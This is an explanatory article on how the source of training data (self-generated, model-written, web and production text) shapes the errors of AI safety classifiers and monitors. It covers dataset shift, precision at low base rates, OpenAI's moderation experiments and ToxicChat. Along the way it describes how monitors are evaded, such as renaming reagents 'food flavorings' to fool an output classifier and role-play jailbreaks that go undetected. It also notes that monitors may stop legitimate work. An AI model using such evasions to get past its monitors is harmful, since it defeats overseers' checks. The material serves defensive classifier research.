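# How the source of training data affects the errors of AI safety classifiers

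## Training sources, deployment traffic and dataset shift

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding assistants because training the main model to refuse dangerous requests does not reliably stop determined people. Some safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned for this task. Others are much smaller and consist of little more than a list of learned weights. A monitor is a safety classifier that runs on live traffic.

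AI safety classifiers learn from labelled examples. A developer can have the model the classifier will guard write them, have a different model write them, collect human text from the web and academic datasets, or sample real conversations. The classifier then works on deployment traffic, the prompts and replies that pass through the system, which rarely looks like the training text. This mismatch affects which harms the classifier misses, how many innocent users it flags, and how much to trust its reported confidence.

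### From text to decision

An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that exploited this separation. For instance, attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to the output classifier, which did not receive the prompt. Anthropic's replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt, batch by batch, as the model generates the reply.

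An activation probe uses a language model's activations as input, rather than the text itself. The activations are long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt, one for each token (a word or a fragment of one). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version for Google's Gemini models. This probe takes the vectors from one layer in the middle of the model, multiplies each by the same vector of learned weights, and averages the results over all the tokens in the prompt. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the computation required, whereas a second language model of comparable capability could double it.

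What comes out is a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision:

flag(x) = 1 if σ(f(x) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

f(x) is the probe's raw output on the text x, b is a learned constant, τ is the threshold, and σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A guard model that outputs a probability of harm also needs a threshold.

Lowering τ catches more harm but also flags more innocent people, so developers have to choose a balance. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Kramár and colleagues chose the τ that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are very rare. A flag doesn't have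 to lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, so the probe can have a higher false-alarm rate than a classifier that makes the final decision.

### Four sources of training text

Self-generated data is training text that the guarded model itself wrote. It is appealing because the replies have the model's own phrasing, so a probe trained on them learns from the activations that go with that phrasing. Some evidence for this comes from a related study, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about another model's activations. In one comparison, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed at 50 million tokens and replaced a web corpus with "on-policy" text, meaning text generated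 by the model under study, in this case its written-out reasoning. The benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.274, which the paper calls a modest effect. The swap changed the kind of text as well as its author, so authorship alone may account for only part of the gain.

Other-model data comes from a language model other than the guarded one. The distinction from self-generated data is not always clear, since the other model may be an earlier version of the guarded model or belong to the same family.

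External data is text that people wrote outside the deployed system, such as web pages, forum posts and academic datasets. It is plentiful, but most of it does not come from conversations with the deployed assistant.

Production data is a labelled sample of deployment traffic. As with self-generated data, the guarded model wrote the replies, but real users wrote the prompts for their own reasons. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), an early example, describes an update to Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. The developers added annotated conversations from the deployment to the safety classifier's training data and retrained it. Its score on deployment data rose from 51.42 to 98.44, while results on the older test sets stayed about the same. The rise somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old classifier had been running throughout the deployment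 and had already let through every unsafe reply in the data.

Developers mix these sources. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on random user traffic with personal details removed, attack prompts from cybersecurity experts, and synthetic multi-turn conversations. Only their harmless examples included real traffic, which is a common arrangement.

Harmful examples are hard to collect from real conversations, partly because they are rare. If 4 conversations in 10,000 are harmful, an annotator who samples at random has to read about 2,500 to find one, and a training set needs hundreds or thousands. Conversation logs also contain personal information, and the harmful ones may contain weapons instructions or accounts of abuse that a company has good reason not to store or share with annotators. Generating the examples with a model avoids much of this. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training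 Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well generated examples work on two stand-in tasks, spam detection and honesty detection. Adding model-written positive examples to a handful of real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

Safeguards on the models used to generate synthetic training data can also block requests for harmful examples. *Baszta* (2026), which documents a Polish-language safety classifier, reports that Microsoft Azure's content filter blocked most requests for synthetic self-harm text. A training set generated this way can therefore have the fewest examples in the categories that need them most.

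### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for a text and y for its label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution p(x, y) says how often each combination of text and label occurs, and there are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

In the first form, p(x) is how often each text appears, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given text counts as harmful. In the second, p(y) is the base rate, or overall share of harmful cases, and p(x|y) is the distribution of texts within each class. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment, and particular kinds of shift are named according to which factor differs.

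Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same, so the mix of texts changes but the label for any given text does not. Long prompts are the standard safety example. A request for help with an attack remains harmful when the user pastes it in front of several hundred thousand tokens of code, but Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts failed on such inputs. Covariate shift would not hurt a classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly for every possible text. Real classifiers fit p(y|x) well where training text is dense and extrapolate elsewhere, and covariate shift moves traffic into the regions where they extrapolate. One response is to make the training text more like the traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model built on the small language model GPT-2, kept only the prompts under 100 characters from a published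 safety dataset, to match the queries that the toll-road operator Transurban received in production. This removes the mismatch in length but not any mismatch in topic or wording.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Harm becomes more or less common, but harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January, the classifier starts to detect it in 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but it is more common, so a cough is much stronger evidence of it than it was in August. In safety work, harm usually becomes rarer instead, because developers often train on sets in which a large share of the examples are harmful, then deploy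 into traffic where almost nothing is. If a score of 0.9 was well calibrated in training, meaning that nine in ten texts with that score were harmful, it will overstate the probability of harm in deployment.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same text would get a different label in deployment than in training. A change in policy causes this. Suppose the training labels treated every working exploit as harmful, but the customer runs a course for penetration testers and wants to allow them. The classifier is now wrong about texts it used to get right, even though no new kind of text has arrived. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, name this kind of change as one of two main reasons why deployed safety classifiers fail, along with traffic that changes over time. They add a layer that estimates when the classifier's verdict is correct under the deployer's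 policy. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed, without retraining them.

These distinctions are older than language models. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000, and econometricians had worked on the related problem of non-random samples since the 1970s. The name "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a volume that Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited in 2009. By then the vocabulary was a mess, with one term covering several ideas and several terms covering one, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed the definitions that the paragraphs above broadly follow. (They say "prior probability shift" for label shift.)

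Moreno-Torres and colleagues also link each kind of shift to a causal direction. Covariate shift applies when the input determines the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud. Label shift applies when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Safety classification can be either kind of problem, depending on what "harmful" means. The text determines the label if "harmful" means that the text breaks a written policy, but if it means that the user intends harm, the intention came first and led to the text.

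Covariate shift and label shift can coincide. When a policy assigns each text a single label with certainty, adding more harmful texts of the same kinds changes both p(x) and p(y) but leaves both conditional distributions unchanged. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the stronger claim that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell covariate shift from label shift by looking at the data alone. Anyone correcting for either shift has to justify that choice by how the data were produced.

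Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased selection of training examples as a cause of dataset shift and categorize it by what the selection depends on. Keeping only short prompts selects on the text and can produce covariate shift. Adding harmful texts until they make up half of the dataset selects on the label and can produce label shift, provided that the added texts resemble the harmful ones already there. Saving only the conversations that an older classifier got wrong selects on both text and label and can produce any of the three types of shift. Generated text is harder to categorize this way because nobody selected it from traffic. It may include requests that no user would write and lack the ones that users do write. Attackers change their prompts in response to the classifier and can cause any type of shift.

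Switching training sources often changes several of these factors together. A forum dataset, for example, has its own topics, share of abuse and annotation guidelines. Moreno-Torres and colleagues offered no method for cases where both factors change at once, and said they considered such shifts impossible to solve for the time being.

### Measuring errors when harm is rare

A classifier with a fixed threshold can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones, and the common error measures differ mainly in what they divide by. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses the older name for precision, positive predictive value, and illustrates it with the share of insurance claims marked as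 fraudulent that really are.

AUROC and AUPRC summarise performance over every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For a classifier that scores at random, AUPRC is roughly the base rate, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test set was harmful.

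Under pure label shift, recall and FPR carry over from the test set to the traffic. Lipton and colleagues prove this in a few lines: the classifier's output depends only on the text, and the texts within each class have not changed. AUROC carries over for the same reason. Precision does not, because it mixes the two classes in whatever proportion they occur. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

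precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In an invented example, a monitor with 90% recall checks one million conversations, of which 400 (0.04%) are harmful. The last row shows the same monitor on a balanced test set of the same size.

| Conversations | Harmful | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 400 | 0.1% | 360 | about 1,000 | about 26% |
| Live traffic | 400 | 0.5% | 360 | about 5,000 | about 7% |
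| Balanced test set | 500,000 | 0.1% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, nearly three in four alarms are false, although the same monitor looks almost flawless on the balanced test set. According to *Censorship Resistance* (2014), when the FPR of a filter on internet traffic is comparable to or larger than the rate at which the target occurs, a good part of what the filter selects, possibly nearly all of it, will be false positives. Perfect recall, which means catching all 400 harmful conversations, would raise precision only to about 29%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to about 42%.

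Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, but this favours harmless users less than it seems to. The weights apply to rates, and the invented traffic has about 2,500 harmless conversations for every harmful one. In that traffic, one missed attack therefore counts as much as roughly 250 false alarms.

Label shift doesn't change AUROC, but AUROC can still mislead here. It averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, while a monitor on live traffic can use only false-positive rates below about 1%. Two classifiers with the same AUROC may have very different true-positive rates in that range.

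The example also assumes that the FPR stays at 0.1% when the monitor moves from the test set to live traffic. This holds only if both contain the same kinds of harmless text, and they may not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first generation of these systems, reports in its appendix that the classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. All of these questions were harmless. If one harmless conversation in a hundred resembled the GPQA chemistry questions, those conversations would add about 0.26 percentage points to the overall FPR, more than twice the 0.1% assumed in the example.

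The classifier that scores best on test data from its training distribution may not perform best on other data. Among the versions that *Baszta* compares, the one with the best score on data like its training set performed worst on data from outside it.

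## OpenAI's 2022 moderation model: web, synthetic and production data compared

In 2022, OpenAI launched a free moderation service that developers could use to check text for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company built the classifier behind it. In one experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on public data, then added synthetic text, then production data, and tested each version on OpenAI's own traffic. The model is long out of date, but few experiments test more directly how the training source changes a classifier's performance.

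The classifier is a small GPT model. The researchers replaced its final layer with eight heads, each scoring one category. Five heads cover the four broad categories above and a harassment category that OpenAI was still improving and had not yet made available to developers. The other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. Some categories are very rare, with self-harm appearing in 0.04% of the user prompts that the researchers sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%.

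### Three training sets and one production test

The smallest training set, PUB, held about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. SYN was PUB plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and MIX was SYN plus 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic. The researchers trained a classifier on each set for up to two passes through the data, with three random seeds each, and averaged the AUPRC on a validation set from production. The last row below is an unweighted average of the eight categories.

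| Category | PUB | SYN | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Violence | .490 | .532 | .640 |
| Harassment | .258 | .326 | .453 |
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .779 | .911 |
| Hateful threats | .393 | .570 | .851 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |
| Average | .385 | .458 | .713 |

Production data improved detection in every category, and for self-harm it turned a nearly useless classifier into a moderately good one. Synthetic examples improved detection in seven categories, usually by less than production data did, and made detection of graphic violence worse. They helped more than production data only for sexual content involving minors (.187 versus .132).

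Because AUPRC covers every threshold, these figures don't show whether the MIX classifier missed fewer harms, raised fewer false alarms, or both. A developer would need recall and FPR at a fixed threshold to predict the effect on users, but the paper does not report them for the three versions.

The validation set is also small, at about 5,500 samples. At a rate of 0.04%, a purely random sample of that size would contain about two cases of self-harm. Either the set contains more harmful text than ordinary traffic, which makes its AUPRC figures higher than live traffic would give, or the figures for the rarest categories depend on a handful of texts. The three columns are still comparable because they use the same validation set. But averaging over random seeds only reduces the randomness from training, so the table doesn't show the uncertainty from the choice of validation texts.

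### Why public text was a poor guide to the traffic

The most obvious difference was that production texts were usually much longer than public ones and contained few-shot prompts, in which a user gives the model several worked examples before the real request. The public datasets were mostly short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. A classifier trained on tweets has to extrapolate to detect one hateful sentence in a long prompt.

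The labels also differed. Academic datasets define abuse in their own ways, and a classifier that learns one definition will make mistakes under another, which is a form of concept shift. A comparison with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives some idea of the effect. On public text labelled under OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's finished classifier scored .797 for hate and .737 for violence, while Perspective scored .691 and .520. On Jigsaw's own dataset of toxic comments, Perspective scored higher in four of the five categories, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on about half of the Jigsaw data. Some of the categories match only roughly (Perspective's "threat" excludes graphic violence, which OpenAI's "violence" includes), so the scores reflect differences in both definitions and quality.

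Markov and colleagues struggled to find public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence, the two categories with the lowest scores in the PUB column.

The classifier also learned some false clues from public data. Human testers found that it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets from academic datasets. The symbol also starts comments in Python and headings in Markdown, so it may well be common in programmers' harmless prompts. The classifier could also flag the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were labeled harmful.

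To look for such clues systematically, the researchers removed tokens from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8, and inspected the short fragments that kept the score high. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. Using other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, they estimated that about 97% of the fragments were truly unsafe. The rest included full stops and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. The check is reassuring about the training set, but it can't find false clues that appear only in production text, where they cause false alarms.

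### Curated templates and bulk generations

The researchers began making the synthetic examples, 69,000 in all, to correct an error in earlier versions of the classifier, which had labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They wrote sentence templates that tended to trigger hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the gap with either a demographic group or an object, such as "black blanket". They labelled the sentences about demographic groups as hateful and those about objects as safe.

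Adding the curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate from .417 to .551. Markov and colleagues think the contrast was responsible. Neither the insult nor the name of the group predicts the label by itself, so the classifier has to learn the combination. The same examples did little for self-harm, which is less surprising given that a sentence about selfish blankets contains little that would help a classifier recognize self-harm.

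OpenAI also used text from GPT-3, its language model at the time. For categories with no public data, the researchers generated initial examples by giving GPT-3 detailed prompts with randomly chosen details. One self-harm prompt specified the narrator, the type of text, the standard of spelling and an unrelated word to include, and excluded the phrase "self-harm". For categories that stayed rare, they showed GPT-3 real harmful examples, asked for more, and sent the results to annotators. They report a "nontrivial" improvement from this.

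Generating text in bulk, by contrast, made performance worse, though the paper gives no figures. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as their existing labelled training set contained, and they assigned labels based on the prompts instead of using annotators. Text was labelled harmful if the prompt asked for harmful text, and safe if all the examples in a few-shot prompt were safe. Any harmless text that GPT-3 wrote when asked for harmful text therefore went into the training set as harmful.

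Previous studies had found that this kind of data helps, but many of them started with only a handful of labels. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled dataset, and Markov and colleagues suspect that noise in the new labels outweighed any benefit from the new text. The two results are therefore weak evidence about whether generated text is good or bad in general. The curated and bulk examples differed in who checked the labels, how much text there was, and whether the examples came in contrasting pairs. Style markers in generated text may also have mattered, but the researchers did not test for them.

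### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Early in the project, OpenAI had a large amount of unlabelled traffic, but its labelled text did not resemble that traffic. To learn from both, the researchers used Wasserstein Distance Guided Domain Adversarial Training (WDAT), which trains a classifier to ignore differences between sources of text.

WDAT divides the network into three parts. The feature extractor f_z, a transformer, converts a text x into a vector. The classification head f_c predicts the harm categories from that vector, and the usual classification loss L_c measures its mistakes on labelled text. The domain critic f_d converts the same vector into a single number. The critic tries to make its average output on the labelled training text, D_s, as different as possible from its average output on production text, D_t:

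L_d = | E_{x∈D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) − E_{x∈D_t} f_d(f_z(x)) |

L_d needs no harm labels, only the knowledge of which texts came from production. The full objective is

min over θ_z, θ_c of { L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d },

where θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the parameters of the three parts and λ, which the researchers set to 0.01, controls how much the critic matters.

Training adjusts the critic's parameters to increase L_d, and the feature extractor's parameters to reduce L_d while keeping L_c low. If one component of the vector indicates that a text is a tweet, the critic can use it to separate public text from production text. The feature extractor therefore lowers the total loss by discarding that component, unless it also helps a lot with predicting harm. The remaining features should relate to harm in both kinds of text.

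The critic could increase L_d by multiplying all its outputs by a large number, without separating the sources any better. The researchers prevented this by keeping all its parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. With this limit, the largest gap the critic can achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, up to a scaling factor. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Older versions of the method used a critic that classified texts by source, and its training signal weakened when the sources were easy to tell apart. Markov and colleagues found the Wasserstein version more stable.

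They repeated the PUB, SYN and MIX comparison with WDAT and another 100,000 unlabelled production samples. These are the changes in AUPRC compared with ordinary training on the same labelled set:

| Category | PUB | SYN | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | +.032 | +.019 | −.004 |
| Hate | +.074 | −.075 | −.025 |
| Violence | +.039 | −.001 | −.007 |
| Harassment | +.111 | +.030 | +.029 |
| Self-harm | +.218 | +.210 | +.011 |
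| Sexual content involving minors | +.167 | −.002 | +.025 |
| Hateful threats | +.250 | +.007 | +.003 |
| Graphic violence | +.288 | +.414 | +.090 |
| Average | +.147 | +.075 | +.015 |

WDAT raised the average AUPRC from .385 to .532 using only existing public labels, a bigger gain than the 69,000 curated synthetic examples gave under ordinary training. Adding the synthetic examples to WDAT training left the average almost unchanged, at .533, although some categories improved and others got worse.

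WDAT lost most of its benefit when the training data included production labels. It still helped with graphic violence on MIX, but it slightly reduced the scores for hate and violence. The researchers suspect that the model could not find features that worked well for both the public datasets and production traffic. Different base rates may also have contributed. If hate is common in the training set and rare in production, making the two sets of vectors look alike forces some hateful training texts to share features with harmless production texts.

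### Choosing which traffic to label

Labelled production data brought the largest gains, but annotators find very little harmful text in random traffic. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts people label next.

Each cycle began with a large random sample of production traffic. The researchers masked personal information, scored the sample with the latest classifier, and selected texts in three ways. They took some at random, so that part of the training data would still reflect the traffic. They took others from the texts that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely to be harmful, and the rest from those that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Finally, they reweighted the selection by metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. This made the selection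 more varied, because a group with 100 times as many samples as another got only 10 times the weight.

OpenAI compared active learning with random sampling by training two classifiers that started from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, it scored 500,000 production samples and labelled about 2,000 of them, which it chose by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning got at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the active learning selection and 0.09% of the random one. Across categories, the increase ranged from 10-fold for sexual content involving minors to 22-fold for hateful threats. The classifier trained with active learning improved more on the production validation set in every category.

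The 22-fold figure is imprecise because random selection found so few hateful threats. They made up 0.03% of the roughly 6,000 texts it selected over three rounds of 2,000, or about two texts. Active learning would have found around 40. One more hateful threat in the random selection would have cut the multiplier by a third, though active learning's advantage would still have been large.

Active learning can overlook harmful texts that the current classifier confidently scores as safe. These texts can enter the training set only through the random portion, and a few thousand random texts contain hardly any examples of a rare harm. The first classifier in this test learned only from public data, so that data influenced which production texts the annotators saw. Later rounds can correct this, but only as the random portion or new kinds of near-miss reveal the overlooked harms. The selected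 texts also contain a much higher proportion of harmful content than production traffic, so the developer has to recalibrate the classifier's scores for the lower base rate.

### How much of the gain comes from the source

The PUB, SYN and MIX sets are nested, and they grow from about 90,000 examples to 159,000 and then 219,000. Each step adds data as well as a new source, so their columns should not be read as a ranking of public, synthetic and production data.

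Dataset size alone is a weak explanation for these differences. The 60,000 production samples raised the average AUPRC by .255, about three and a half times as much as the 69,000 synthetic examples had, even though extra data usually helps less as a training set grows. The bulk GPT-3 examples added a lot of text but made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues also warn that academic data can reduce performance once a project has enough properly labelled samples, which would be odd if only volume mattered.

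The number of harmful examples is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paper does not break down the 60,000 production samples by category, but OpenAI collected production data through active learning. At the rates in the active-learning test, 60,000 texts would include about 1,100 cases of self-harm, compared with about 54 in a random selection. The jump from .086 to .621 may therefore be due as much to the number of self-harm examples as to their coming from real users.

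The labelling also changed with the source. OpenAI's annotators labelled the production samples under OpenAI's definitions, after regular sessions to settle borderline cases. They also labelled the web pages in PUB, but it is unclear from the paper whether they relabelled the academic samples. Some of the advantage of a classifier trained on MIX may come from training on more examples that follow the same labelling conventions as the validation set.

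Production traffic can also contain near-copies. An application that wraps every request in the same few-shot prompt could supply very similar texts to both the training set and the validation set, and the paper does not mention removing them. This repetition is partly a real advantage of production data, since the same application will keep sending similar traffic. But it would also make the validation results overstate how well the classifier works on new applications.

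The "synthetic" step is the hardest to interpret. SYN contains text from hand-written templates, and the paper reports that OpenAI also used model generations to patch weaknesses, but it does not give the proportions. The step therefore cannot show the separate effects of self-generated data and data from other models. It is also unclear which of these categories GPT-3's text would belong to, because the paper does not say which models received the production traffic.

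A cleaner experiment would train every classifier on the same base set plus an equal number of texts from a single source. Each source's texts would include the same number of harmful examples in each category, and the same annotators would label them all. Without those controls, the comparison is good evidence for labeling production traffic and actively searching it for harm, but weaker evidence that who wrote the text made the difference.

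### OpenAI's classifiers since 2022

OpenAI has kept the main parts of this recipe but has published much less about the proportions. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text and covers advice on illegal acts. Only about 5% of the 2022 training set was non-English. The new model improved on its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages OpenAI tested, but the announcement does not describe the training data that made this possible.

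OpenAI's later *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) briefly describes the same model's training data as a combination of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data. It gives no quantities and no new comparison of sources, and it repeats the earlier rise from .417 to .551 as its figure for the benefit of synthetic examples.

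It does report AUPRC on what appears to be the public test set from the earlier paper. The score for violence rose from .737 to .875 and the score for graphic violence from .606 to .822, while hate stayed about level (.797 and .790) and sexual content fell from .970 to .950. The underlying model and some category definitions also changed between the two versions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training data.

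OpenAI has also tried to make its classifiers less dependent on labelled examples. A conventional safety classifier learns its policy only indirectly, from the labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight guard models that take the policy and the text as input and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. Their design follows that of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

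This approach handles concept shift better because a developer can rewrite the policy. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform these models. In OpenAI's internal test, which counted a case as right only if the verdicts under several policies were all correct, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of cases right and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%.

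Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computation. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses two stages, as Anthropic does. Small, high-recall classifiers like those in its moderation service run first and pass the text they flag to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner never receives harmful text that the small classifiers miss, so the training data of those classifiers matter as much as before for missed harms.

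For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI added activation probes to this first stage on two of the family's three models. According to the system card, OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The card does not identify who or what wrote the training text. The evaluation set combines borderline or high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not observed in production. The whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose these cases to be difficult, so the figures do not estimate recall on ordinary traffic, and the table does not include false-positive rates.

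According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the main model's refusals for biological and chemical risks separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. The card lists synthetic, production and "semi-synthetic" examples as training data for the refusals, but this list does not cover the classifiers.

Astra also runs with a new monitor that checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity. A training set built around cyberattacks could easily contain too few harmless examples of either kind of task.

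## ToxicChat, WildGuard and ExpGuard: what chatbot logs add to training data

OpenAI could label its own traffic, but most researchers who build safety classifiers have no deployed chatbot to collect it from. Since 2023 they have been able to use published logs from other people's chatbots. These logs are external data for a classifier that will guard a different system, but they resemble the traffic it will classify much more than tweets or forum posts do.

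### Real queries to an open chatbot

For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled queries that people sent between 30 March and 12 April 2023 to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed personal information, non-English text and prompts of fewer than three words.

Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. In a trial on 720 prompts, they agreed 96.11% of the time and found 7.22% of the prompts toxic. To save work on the rest, they ran the prompts through Perspective API and accepted any that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading them. In the trial, this shortcut would have missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. Two people read each remaining prompt and settled disagreements by discussion, and the team used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts the annotators had missed. The finished dataset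 has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.10% are toxic. That is about twice the share that OpenAI's annotators found in random production text, though the definitions differed. The toxic prompts include jailbreaks (1.75% of the dataset), which try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

Lin and colleagues split the data at random into training and test halves, and scored classifiers only on the 2,853 test prompts that people had labelled. Of these, 362 (12.7%) are toxic. The test therefore has a higher share of toxic prompts than the original traffic did, and it does not count false alarms on the prompts that nobody read.

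### Classifiers trained on other text

Existing classifiers did badly on this test. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts and Perspective caught 2.7%. Most of the prompts that each tool flagged were toxic, so lower thresholds would have helped, but Lin and colleagues found no threshold at which either tool separated toxic from harmless prompts well. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct, a lower share than flagging prompts at random would have given.

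OpenAI's result is the most surprising because its classifier was trained partly on production traffic. However, that traffic came from other applications, and OpenAI's annotators labelled it under a policy that did not treat jailbreaks as a category of harm.

To compare training sources more directly, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, five times on each of several datasets. The table gives the average results on ToxicChat as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

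| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen (text written by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from web pages) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with earlier chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
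| All outside datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat's training half | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The combined set also includes film reviews, and a classifier trained only on these had an F1 of zero. The best outside dataset came from conversations with chatbots, although its F1 varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 8.0). Training on all the outside datasets together gave a lower score than training on either of the best two alone.

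The classifiers trained on outside data tended to miss toxicity phrased as a request. People on social media usually state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which can be polite. The classifiers had even more trouble with jailbreaks, many of which ask the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions and contain no abusive language. The classifier trained on ToxiGen caught most jailbreaks, but it also flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts.

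Lin and colleagues cut the larger datasets down, so the amount of training data does not explain ToxicChat's advantage. Labelling might explain part of it, since the same four people labelled both halves of ToxicChat. Both halves also came from the same two weeks of the same demo, so they could share near-identical jailbreaks, and the researchers do not list deduplication among their preprocessing steps.

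Even the classifier trained on ToxicChat missed 31% of the toxic prompts. It also flagged about 3% of the harmless ones, which is too many for a system that refuses every flagged request.

### WildGuard: removing one source at a time

RoBERTa is a small model, and each of these classifiers except the combined one learned from a single dataset. WildGuard is a guard model with 7 billion parameters and a mixed training set, which makes it possible to test whether chat logs still matter when a classifier has plenty of other data. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

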